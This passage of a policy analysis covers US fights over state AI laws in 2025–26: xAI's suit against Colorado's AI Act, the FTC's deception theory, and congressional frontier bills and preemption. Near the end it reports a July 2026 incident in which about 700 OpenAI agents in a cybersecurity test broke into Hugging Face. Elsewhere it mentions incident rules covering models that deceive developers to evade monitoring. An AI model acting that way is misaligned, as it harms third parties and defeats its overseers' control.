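### Why SB 53 dropped out

The White House does not seem to have explained the change. Some Republican governors, including Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, had objected to overriding state AI laws. Other late edits, including the exemptions and a new sentence about protecting children and respecting copyright, look like concessions to such critics. But DeSantis and Sanders had little reason to defend a California law, so their objections explain the exemptions better than they explain the missing reference to SB 53.

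Colorado's law was probably also a better example than SB 53 for arguing against state regulation. Colorado's governor had signed it with reservations, and the claim that it makes AI less truthful appeals to Republicans who already dislike disparate-impact liability. SB 53 mostly requires a few rich companies to publish their safety plans, and Anthropic, a leading AI lab, had praised it.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, wants a federal framework to distinguish "protections, such as child safety and transparency" from "Colorado-style ideological mandates". On that view, Colorado's law could help SB 53 survive by making a transparency law look reasonable. But the institute was commenting on the order after Trump signed it, so its view is poor evidence of why he left SB 53 out.

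The administration wanted to act against SB 53 in November and gave itself nearly the same powers in its December order, so anger at Colorado's law probably did not cause its hostility to frontier laws. The spillover from Colorado's law was real but limited. It gave officials a more convenient argument, because they could defend the order by talking about ideology and false results without having to explain why a state should lose broadband money over a law on catastrophic risks.

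### xAI sues, and the Justice Department joins

On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, to stop the 2024 law from taking effect. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) contains six constitutional claims.

xAI describes its chatbot Grok as a "high-risk" system under the law because customers can use it to screen résumés, process mortgage documents or help review medical images. This is the problem of the manager with thirty résumés, seen from the developer's side. xAI would have owed a duty of care over decisions it could not observe, with a penalty of $20,000 per violation.

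xAI's legal case against Colorado's law drew some of its best material from the state's own officials. Weeks after signing the law, Governor Polis had joined Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, in announcing that they wanted to revise it. In May 2025, Polis, Weiser and other leading officials asked legislators to delay it until January 2027. Weiser, who had to defend the law against xAI, had called it "really problematic" that August. Opponents of California's SB 53 would find it harder to cite similar criticism from state officials, because Newsom's office had worked on the bill.

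xAI also quoted Trump's order on the dangers of a patchwork. Two weeks later the federal government joined the case on xAI's side, the first time it had tried to invalidate a state AI law under the order, according to the National Law Review. The law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* suggests that this may be the start of an effort to override state AI laws through the courts, because attempts to do so in Congress had failed.

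The Justice Department argued that the law itself caused discrimination. In its reasoning, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, employers and other deployers would have to monitor their results, would inevitably find disparities, and would then adjust their software by race or sex to avoid liability. This is the older objection to disparate impact. It overlooks that the Denver retailer could have stopped counting gaps in work history against anybody if those gaps were causing the disparity.

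Colorado's law gave the Justice Department an unusually easy place to start challenging state AI laws, and a frontier law probably would not. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the United States an automatic right to join an equal-protection case if the attorney general certifies that it is of general public importance. Chief Judge Daniel Domenico relied on that right when he let the government in on April 24, the day it asked. A law about catastrophic risk, such as California's SB 53, does not sort people by race or sex, so a credible equal-protection case against it is hard to imagine. The Justice Department could still bring its own suit against California or ask a judge for permission to join someone else's.

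### Which claims could work against a frontier law

xAI's equal-protection claim concerns an exemption in the 2024 law. Colorado did not count it as algorithmic discrimination if a company used AI solely to expand a pool of applicants or customers in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI argues that the state was banning some racial preferences and rewarding others. The company probably reads too much into the exemption, which would have protected a retailer that advertised its jobs more widely, but not obviously one that gave some applicants extra points. In any case, frontier laws such as SB 53 have no such exemption to attack.

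xAI argues that Colorado's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination would force it to change Grok's output to match the state's views, in violation of the First Amendment. That argument would not apply well to SB 53 either, because SB 53 does not prescribe what a model may say. Each laboratory decides how to reduce the risks and then has to follow its own framework.

The attack on Colorado's disclosure duties is much more dangerous for frontier laws. Courts use three tests for laws that make companies publish information, as Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain:

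- Strict scrutiny requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling state interest. Laws rarely survive it.
- Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The state needs a substantial interest, and the law must directly serve it without being more extensive than necessary.
- The most lenient test, from the 1985 case *Zauderer*, covers disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". Most laws survive it.

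xAI wants strict scrutiny for Colorado's disclosures, and much of its reasoning would apply to SB 53. It argues that judging a risk and choosing how to reduce it is subjective, so a developer that has to publish its judgment is giving an opinion. A summary of a catastrophic-risk assessment is open to the same objection. xAI also says the disclosures are unnecessary because many laboratories already publish reports on bias, and several of them publish safety frameworks too.

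xAI's suggestion that Colorado could test the models itself is less useful against SB 53. A state can ask Grok to rank a thousand invented résumés. It can't find out that way how well a laboratory protects an unreleased model from theft, or what the laboratory's staff use it for.

It is harder to predict whether a disclosure about catastrophic risk would count as "uncontroversial." xAI relies on the moral and political dispute over what counts as discrimination, and a frontier law avoids that dispute. But courts have also struck down cancer warnings about the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger, according to Sokhansanj and Arnold. Experts also disagree about catastrophic AI risk, and the leaked draft's phrase "purely speculative suspicion" could summarize the argument that such a disclosure is controversial.

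The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has decided two cases that bear on the two halves of SB 53. In the first, it blocked a law that made social media companies report on hate speech, misinformation and other topics chosen by the state. But it suggested that a state could make companies disclose their existing moderation policies, which is close to SB 53's requirement to publish a safety framework. In the second, it blocked a law that made online services report on the risks their products posed to children and the steps they took to reduce them. That requirement looks uncomfortably similar to SB 53's risk summaries, although people disagree much less about whether a biological weapon is harmful than about what counts as "harmful content".

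xAI had tried the disclosure argument in California before it sued Colorado. Around the start of 2026, it challenged AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on March 4 to block the law. He treated the disclosures as commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models, as excerpts published by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, show. He applied the intermediate test and found it too early to decide whether the law demanded more than necessary, but he also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win.

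One of xAI's arguments in that case is a small example of attempted spillover. The company tried to make a neutral disclosure law look like a discrimination law, presumably because a discrimination law is easier to attack as political. It claimed that AB 2013 was really meant to root out certain kinds of bias in training data. Bernal rejected this because the language about bias came from a supporter's testimony, and the statute required no disclosures about bias. The text of SB 53 would make such an argument even harder to sustain.

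xAI has appealed. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, has asked the Ninth Circuit to apply a lenient test to accurate information about commercial products. The ruling will matter more to SB 53 than anything a judge decides in Denver, because it will bind federal trial courts in California. Colorado belongs to a different circuit, so a judge in California could simply disagree with a ruling there.

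A loss for Colorado could still have done some damage. Sokhansanj and Arnold warn that a badly designed statute can "create precedent that makes better statutes harder to sustain". They note that the Supreme Court tightened the limits on compelled disclosure in a case about abortion, and courts now apply that decision to warnings about product risks. Colorado's 2024 law tied its disclosures to one of the most divisive subjects in American politics, which they advise legislators not to do.

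xAI also makes two claims about interstate commerce. It says Colorado was regulating business in other states, because the law protected residents wherever they were. If a Colorado resident saw a doctor in Nevada and the clinic used Grok to make a decision about her care, xAI could have been liable. This argument would be weak against SB 53, because xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California. It would work better against New York or Illinois, which are regulating companies based elsewhere. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that effects outside a state do not automatically invalidate its law, as xAI acknowledges.

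The other commerce claim rests on a balancing test that invalidates a law if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. Opponents could bring this claim against any state's frontier law, and the patchwork argument would fit it easily, but they would have more trouble showing a heavy burden. xAI says Colorado's law might have required it to retrain Grok for the whole country, but a company can publish a safety framework without changing its product.

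Vagueness is a better objection to earlier frontier bills than to current frontier laws. xAI complains that Colorado left terms such as "reasonable care" and "credible report" undefined and let the attorney general decide what they meant. Courts routinely apply "reasonable care" in negligence cases, so that phrase is not xAI's strongest example. SB 1047 relied on the same phrase, while SB 53 mostly uses numerical thresholds and deadlines. Wiener's cuts after the veto therefore also made his law easier to defend in court.

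### A freeze that both sides requested

No judge has ruled on any of xAI's claims against Colorado. xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser jointly asked the court to pause the case and the law's enforcement, and Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed on April 27. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) gives practical reasons, such as saving the parties the cost of litigation, and does not discuss the Constitution. The pause therefore does not show that Colorado's law was unconstitutional.

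Weiser gave up little by agreeing, since he had already criticized the law and legislators introduced its replacement four days after he agreed. But the order also covers any replacement enacted in the same session, including the narrower 2026 law. xAI must ask for an injunction within 28 days after Weiser adopts final rules. Weiser can't open an investigation or sue over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on that request.

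Lawyers describe the scope of this protection differently. Jenner & Block wrote that Colorado had agreed not to enforce the law against xAI, but the order bars Weiser from acting on "alleged violations" in general. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) also reported it that way. If that reading is right, the Denver retailer is protected too.

The only new entry on the case's docket between April and November 16 was a lawyer's withdrawal in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Weiser's rules were still drafts on October 26, when Crenshaw asked for a binding grace period. If Weiser adopts the final rules on January 1, 2027, xAI will have until January 29 to file, and the state won't be able to penalize companies for anything they do up to two weeks after the court's ruling. That is a grace period of unknown length,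 though a rejected applicant could still sue under older discrimination laws.

xAI will have to rewrite much of its case if it continues. The 2026 law has no duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and no public statement about discrimination risks, so the claims about Grok's answers and equal protection have lost most of their target. The developer's remaining disclosures go to business customers and describe how to use a product, which makes them look much more like ordinary commercial speech. Colorado's retreat may therefore have done frontier laws a favor, by making it less likely that a court will use a politically charged statute to set a broad precedent against AI disclosures.

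### The FTC's theory of deception

Trump's order gave the FTC, the federal consumer-protection agency, until March 11 to explain when federal law overrides state laws that alter AI's "truthful outputs". The commission released a nine-page proposal on July 1 after a 2–0 vote, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*, and took public comments until July 31. It is unclear whether the commission has since adopted a final version. AI Law Wiki's *FTC AI Policy Statement 2026* reports that the agency issued its statement on March 11, but that was only the deadline.

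The FTC bases its argument on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. People generally expect accurate predictions and recommendations from AI. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* explains that a company may therefore be deceiving them if it deliberately steers its system away from what they expect, even to comply with a state law. A state law that requires such steering would then force companies to break federal law, which prevails in a conflict. In its announcement, the FTC wrote that Colorado's law "appears to coerce companies" into changing their models' output to advance the state's ideological aims.

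Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, points out that Colorado had repealed its 2024 law seven weeks earlier. PPC Land describes the revised law as the target, but that law no longer contains the duty in dispute. The administration was still using the 2024 law as its main example even though there was nothing left to override, probably because the example had become so useful.

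The theory was doubtful even when applied to the original 2024 law. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) describes the theory as concerning steering toward "undisclosed objectives". Colorado's law would have required the vendor of the retailer's ranking tool to tell the retailer and the public how it managed the risk of discrimination. A vendor that disclosed its adjustments to the tool would have hidden very little, and could apparently have complied with both Colorado law and the FTC.

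It is also unclear what a "truthful" ranking of job applicants would be. Correcting the bias in Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool, for example, could have made it better at identifying strong candidates. The FTC's argument is stronger where a change makes predictions worse. A lending model might have to ignore a factor that predicts default well because using it disadvantages one group. A bank that bought the model without being told this might reasonably feel misled.

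The digital-rights group EFF (2026) asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. It argued that the policy would violate the First Amendment by making the agency a judge of which AI answers are accurate enough, and that adding disclaimers would make this worse. This objection to a federal policy closely resembles xAI's complaint about Colorado. EFF also argued that the FTC can't override state AI laws that Congress has left alone, and that officials could use such a vague policy to informally pressure AI companies.

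EFF's point about Congress seems the most important for the states. The FTC's proposal is guidance, so a state could keep enforcing its law until a court accepted the FTC's reasoning. But a company might hesitate to comply with a state law if the FTC had told it that compliance could be deceptive, which could weaken the law even without a court ruling.

This particular theory poses little threat to frontier laws. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, the proposal contains no objection to blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks, and those safeguards are among the most likely to appear in a laboratory's safety framework. A company that trains its model to refuse questions about biological weapons is steering its answers, but SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they reduce such risks, so users who read the framework could hardly claim that the company hid the steering.

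## Congress: from a moratorium to frontier bills that keep state law

An act of Congress can override a state law, which an executive order can't do. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried and failed to suspend nearly every state AI law at once. Members of Congress then drafted bills that would have displaced California's frontier law, SB 53, but left most rules on hiring software alone. That is an odd result if Colorado's algorithmic-discrimination law was what turned federal politicians against state AI regulation. By December 2026, the three most serious AI bills before Congress were all frontier bills, and none would displace a stronger state law.

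### The ten-year ban

The 2025 moratorium, part of a large budget bill, would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. A late compromise cut the period to five years. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led the effort and argued that state regulation would impede the market's growth, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

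The moratorium would have covered state laws that "limit," "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, except those that make AI easier to adopt, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. "Automated decision systems" is a common legislative term for hiring and lending software, so the drafters plainly meant to cover laws like Colorado's. The word "models" would have covered frontier laws too, but no state had one yet. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 almost three months after the vote. Colorado's law was due to take effect in seven months, which made it a much more immediate target.

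If the ban had passed in its original form, California could not have enforced SB 53 until 2035. It is unclear how often the ban's supporters cited Colorado's law as an example. They had plenty of others, because legislators across the country had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills that year and Cruz's argument about growth would apply to almost any state regulation.

The ban also drew wide opposition because it was so broad. State attorneys general and privacy groups opposed it, and more than 260 state legislators called it "reckless". Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology counted child-safety, consumer, civil-rights and states'-rights groups among the opponents. Most of these groups were protecting other state laws and had little reason to care about a law on biological weapons and runaway models, but future frontier laws benefited from their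 opposition. Supporters of discrimination laws thus helped defeat a ban that those laws may have helped provoke.

Senators disliked preemption less than the 99 to 1 vote suggests. In November 2025, Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, tried to put a similar ban into the annual defense bill. President Trump supported him in a social media post, complaining of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" and accusing some states of trying to "embed DEI ideology into AI models". Trump did not name Colorado, but the leaked draft of his executive order, dated the next day, contained the same accusation against Colorado's law. He was using a complaint about discrimination laws to argue for a ban that would presumably have covered frontier laws too. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, called the proposal "a poison pill", and it also failed.

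### Developing a model and using one

In March 2026, the White House published a framework for federal legislation that treated developing AI differently from using it. The White House argued that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. It also wanted Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" but keep general laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

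If Congress banned state rules about AI development, it would mostly remove frontier laws, which apply to the laboratories that train models. State duties on companies that use AI, such as a Denver retailer that ranks job applicants with a model, would survive unless Congress decided that they were an undue burden. There is some logic to leaving only use to the states, because the retailer makes a decision about a particular applicant in a particular place, while the laboratory sells the same model everywhere.

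Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, used this distinction in the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft released on June 4. For three years, it would block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but leave in place laws on their use and deployment. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Trahan's office, lists the state laws the bill would affect. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", meaning that federal rules would replace them and state attorneys general could help enforce those rules. California's law on training-data summaries, AB 2013, would simply lapse. Civil-rights and workplace laws would survive.

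Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the bill did not distinguish between "federalizing" a state law and preempting it. For California, the difference was mainly that Congress would replace SB 53 as well as preempt it.

The line between development and use is not always clear. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that many state laws cover both, for instance by requiring documents or risk assessments before anyone uses a system in employment. When a retailer uses a tool to rank applicants, Colorado's 2026 law requires the vendor to describe the tool's training data and the retailer to notify applicants. The vendor could argue that its requirement regulates development, but the retailer could not say the same of the notice. Frontier laws raise a similar problem. SB 53 requires a laboratory to assess the risks of its own internal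 use of a model, which a California lawyer could reasonably call a rule about use.

The federal rules in the June draft would have been stricter than the state ones in some ways and looser in others. Illinois's auditors don't judge a laboratory's safety framework itself, but under the draft a licensed outside organization would have done so at least every six months. However, the draft would have allowed 15 days to report safety incidents except in emergencies, while New York and Illinois require reports within 72 hours. The draft's definition of an incident also left out models that deceive their developers to evade monitoring, which New York's law covers.

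*The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026) would have required the audits to start within a year of enactment and ended the whole audit section after three years unless Congress renewed it. Laboratories might therefore have faced only about two years of mandatory audits.

### A smaller target in July

Few ordinary businesses had a reason to fight the June draft. In *The Great American AI Act* (2026), McGuireWoods told companies merely using AI that they might be overestimating the draft's importance to them. One exception was a provision that required employers to disclose when AI had contributed to a mass layoff. Much of the reported criticism came from people who wanted strong AI rules. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake".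 His group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed it because of preemption.

The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal attempt so far but advised Congress not to pass it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, seven weeks after the draft. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development or use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order could last 45 days and a final one 90 days. Ignoring either order could bring fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. No state frontier law gives officials this power. The sponsors also added deceptive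 models to the definition of an incident and dropped the layoff disclosures.

The new preemption clause blocked state rules on only three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. The summary names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause covered. So the narrower clause preserved almost every state AI law except the frontier laws.

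| Federal text | Frontier laws such as SB 53 | Rules on employers' hiring software | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium (2025) | Blocked, though none existed yet | Blocked | Blocked |
| White House framework (March 2026) | Blocked | Blocked if an "undue burden" | Probably blocked |
| Great American AI Act draft (June) | Replaced for three years | Kept | Blocked for three years |
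| FRONTIER Act (July) | Replaced | Kept | Probably kept |
| Senate draft (September) | Probably overridden | Unclear | Unclear |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act, SAFE AI Act (November and December) | Kept where stronger | Apparently kept | Apparently kept |

This divided the coalition that had defeated the moratorium. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, opposed the June draft but endorsed the July bill, according to Capitol Releases. *What They're Saying*, a press release from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, collects praise from a wide range of groups, including several that work on AI safety. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he thought it would be difficult to pass. Such releases leave out critics, but some of the people quoted had publicly criticized the June draft.

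Some objections remained. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, did not want state laws to lapse before their federal replacements were ready. The Commerce Department would have had 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so the gap could have lasted half a year or more. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the preemption clause and the loss of the whistleblower protections in the June draft. The essay *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* similarly objects that an employee could report an incident through the bill's confidential channel, but the bill would not stop the company from firing her for it.

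Supporters of a frontier bill were now using the old arguments against AI regulation to promote it. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Congressman Jay Obernolte's office promises that the bill will "prevent a patchwork of state regulations" and avoid undermining innovation. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praised the bill for overseeing a handful of companies and leaving "the rest of the ecosystem alone". The contrast with discrimination laws may have helped the bill, although Hammond did not mention Colorado.

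### Cruz's duty of care and the December bills

By September, Cruz was helping to write his own frontier bill in negotiations with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block unsafe models. Companies could challenge these blocks in court.

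The draft included a "duty of care", which state legislators had spent the previous year removing from both discrimination and frontier bills. The senator who had led the campaign to stop states from regulating AI was now considering a stricter federal standard than SB 53. His draft would still override state AI laws, but nobody had published the text, so it was unclear whether it would displace only frontier laws or nearly as much as the 2025 moratorium would have.

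Congress was still moving slowly. As of mid-September, none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Two other senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, were pressing for a vote on their AI bill (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, and two more proposals followed around the start of December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would preempt stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

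The federal rules would therefore set a minimum, and states could require more. If Congress allowed 15 days for an incident report, for example, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline.

The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like Trahan, he would rely on independent organizations to do the testing.

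The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. The Commerce Department's AI center could also limit how fast a company's models improve, or require human oversight of AI research, which in effect would let it ban fully automated research. Most of these measures would start only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the draft's biggest problem.

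The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three bills with a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah, where White House opposition defeated a state frontier bill in February. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, although Trahan says they are still talking. He had presented the July bill as a way to prevent a patchwork of state laws, so Trahan may have lost her Republican partner because the revised bill dropped preemption.

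### What moved the debate

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents joined the attack. Before the attack, opponents of frontier bills could call loss of control hypothetical, as the American Innovators Network had done in New York.

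Advocates began citing the incident immediately. Caleb Knapp of Secure AI Now did so within a week of the FRONTIER Act's introduction. In September, a coalition demanded binding federal standards in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), citing the summer's "multi-agent AI incidents" and several whistleblowers' accounts. The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

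The incidents probably explain why Congress became more willing to regulate frontier models, but they are a less convincing explanation for why the later bills kept state laws. Trahan's office credits the narrower preemption in July to seven weeks of feedback, most of which came before the attack on Hugging Face could have had much effect. The Senate negotiators still wanted to override state laws in September, when they knew about the attack. After an alarming incident, a senator may conclude either that the country needs one strong federal rule or that it should keep every safeguard it has. The coalition took the second view in its letter, asking Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

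Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed mandatory outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers use a much stronger model to help build the next one. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman then called for standards to keep people in control. Brockman was also a donor to the super PAC that had attacked Alex Bores over New York's frontier law.

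David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The leaked draft order had accused supporters of SB 53 of the same thing. The suspicion is reasonable in general, because a rich laboratory can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than a new rival can, but it fits these proposals less well. Amodei's waiting period would mostly slow whichever company is ahead. The July FRONTIER Act applied ongoing outside assessment only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, thresholds that no start-up is likely to meet.

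Sacks's objection reflected only part of the administration's policy by then. In June the White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), and Trump had set up only voluntary reviews of new models. By December, a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues write that Schiff's licensing system would in effect formalize what the administration was already doing. The White House had called Utah's much milder bill "unfixable" ten months earlier.

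The midterm elections are a more likely reason for the change on state law. Democrats won control of Congress and will take over in January 2027. Trahan's revision came out about two weeks after the vote, when she had less need to offer preemption in return for Republican support. The timing suggests a link but doesn't prove much, because safety groups had been asking her to drop preemption since June. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends will have to start again. Trump can veto what the next Congress passes, so preemption could easily return as a condition of his signature.

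### Colorado's part in the federal fight

Most of the evidence that opponents cited discrimination laws comes from 2025. The moratorium explicitly covered automated decision systems, and Trump complained about "Woke AI" when he tried to revive it. In 2026, the reported arguments over the federal frontier bills were about preemption, whistleblowers, who should test models and whether the rules were strong enough. Industry groups were among the opponents of the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), but fear of impact assessments for employers would have made little sense as a reason to oppose it.

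Several people involved in the fights over both discrimination laws and frontier AI rules treated the two very differently. Musk's company sued to stop Colorado's law in April, and in September he supported a slowdown in frontier AI development. Cruz first backed a moratorium on state AI laws and later a federal duty of care. They may have objected to state regulation, or to discrimination law in particular, but not to all AI rules.

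The changes in the drafts don't fit a backlash against Colorado either. If anger at discrimination laws had driven the demand for preemption in 2026, Obernolte would have had good reason to preempt those laws in his bill. Instead, he and Trahan explicitly protected them and displaced state frontier laws, partly because they were writing frontier rules themselves and a national standard fits naturally with those. The White House's argument that AI development is inherently interstate would have been just as strong if Colorado had never regulated hiring software.

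The fight over discrimination laws may still have delayed frontier legislation. Republicans spent much of 2025 trying to stop states from regulating AI before Congress had seriously discussed what to require of laboratories, and Trump used laws like Colorado's to justify doing so first. Preemption then became the main obstacle for safety groups that otherwise liked much of the June draft. Colorado's law probably accounts for only a small part of any delay, because Republicans had many other reasons to want preemption, including the argument that companies would face a patchwork of state laws.

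## What the cases share, where they differ, and what wider data show

Opponents of discrimination bills in Virginia and Texas cited Colorado's law as a warning, and California's Chamber of Commerce later cited the law that replaced it as a milder example to follow. In the recorded objections to state frontier AI bills, no opponent cited Colorado as a warning or as an example to follow.

| Bill | Year | Kind | Party in control | Outcome | Main stated objection | Did opponents cite a discrimination law? |
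|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut SB 2 | 2024 | Discrimination | Democrats | Senate passed it; no House vote | Too early; innovation; patchwork | No, Colorado's came later |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | 2024 | Discrimination | Democrats | Signed; replaced in 2026 before it took effect | Innovation; patchwork | None recorded |
| Virginia HB 2094 | 2025 | Discrimination | Democratic legislature, Republican governor | Vetoed | Small firms; jobs; innovation | Yes, Colorado's |
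| Texas HB 1709 | 2025 | Discrimination | Republicans | Replaced by HB 149, which bans only intentional discrimination | Vague and burdensome duties | Yes, Colorado's |
| Connecticut SB 2 | 2025 | Discrimination, cut to disclosure | Democrats | Senate passed it; no House vote | Innovation; too early | None recorded |
| California SB 7, then SB 947 | 2025–26 | Workplace decisions | Democrats | SB 7 vetoed; narrower SB 947 signed | Too broad | None recorded |
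| California AB 1018 | 2025–26 | Discrimination | Democrats | Died without a final Senate vote | Cost; too broad | Yes, Colorado's 2026 law |
| Connecticut SB 5 | 2026 | Mixed | Democrats | Signed | Patchwork | None recorded |
| California SB 1047 | 2024 | Frontier | Democrats | Vetoed | Innovation; selects models by size, not use | None recorded |
| California SB 53 | 2025 | Frontier | Democrats | Signed | Outside audits; burden on smaller developers | None recorded |
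| New York RAISE Act | 2025 | Frontier | Democrats | Signed after the governor weakened it | Innovation; patchwork; vague duties | No law, but one group attacked it together with a discrimination bill |
| Utah HB 286 | 2026 | Frontier | Republicans | Died after the White House opposed it | Conflict with the president's AI agenda | None recorded |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2026 | Frontier | Democrats | Signed | Liability; standards; open models | None recorded |
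| FRONTIER Act (Congress) | 2026 | Frontier | Republicans | Introduced, then revised | Preemption of state laws | None recorded |

"None recorded" covers only public letters, veto messages and press reports. A lobbyist may well have brought up Colorado in a governor's office without anyone writing it down.

In a 2025 memo, the American Innovators Network attacked two New York bills as a single threat: the RAISE Act, a frontier bill, and Senator Kristen Gonzalez's New York AI Act (S 1169), a discrimination bill. S 1169 would ban high-risk systems that produce algorithmic discrimination or have not passed an independent audit, according to *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a survey of that year's bills for the Future of Privacy Forum. Governor Hochul still signed a weakened RAISE Act. The New York Senate has passed S 1169 twice, most recently in 2026, when it sent the bill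 to the Assembly in June, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, an article by Engine, a group that represents start-ups.

President Trump's December 2025 executive order is the clearest example of an official citing Colorado's law to justify measures that could apply to a frontier AI law. It is not in the table because it isn't a bill.

### Fourteen rows, far fewer independent cases

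Discrimination bills did worse than frontier bills, but how much worse depends on what counts as success. Excluding California's workplace bills and Connecticut's mixed one, the table has six broad discrimination bills and five state frontier bills. If success means that a governor signed the bill or its replacement, two discrimination bills (Colorado's and Texas's) and three frontier bills succeeded. If it means that the bill's main duties are in force in December 2026, no discrimination bill succeeded and only one frontier bill did. The New York and Illinois frontier laws don't start until January 2027.

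Colorado is especially hard to score. Its 2026 law dropped the duty to prevent discrimination, but also removed exemptions for banks and credit unions and probably lowered the threshold for regulating a tool, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*. More companies may have duties under the new law, though those duties are lighter.

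The empty entries in the last column are weaker evidence than they look. If opponents cited a discrimination law in 45 percent of fights over frontier bills, five independent fights would still produce no citations about one time in twenty. So opponents probably didn't cite Colorado's law routinely, but they could have cited it occasionally.

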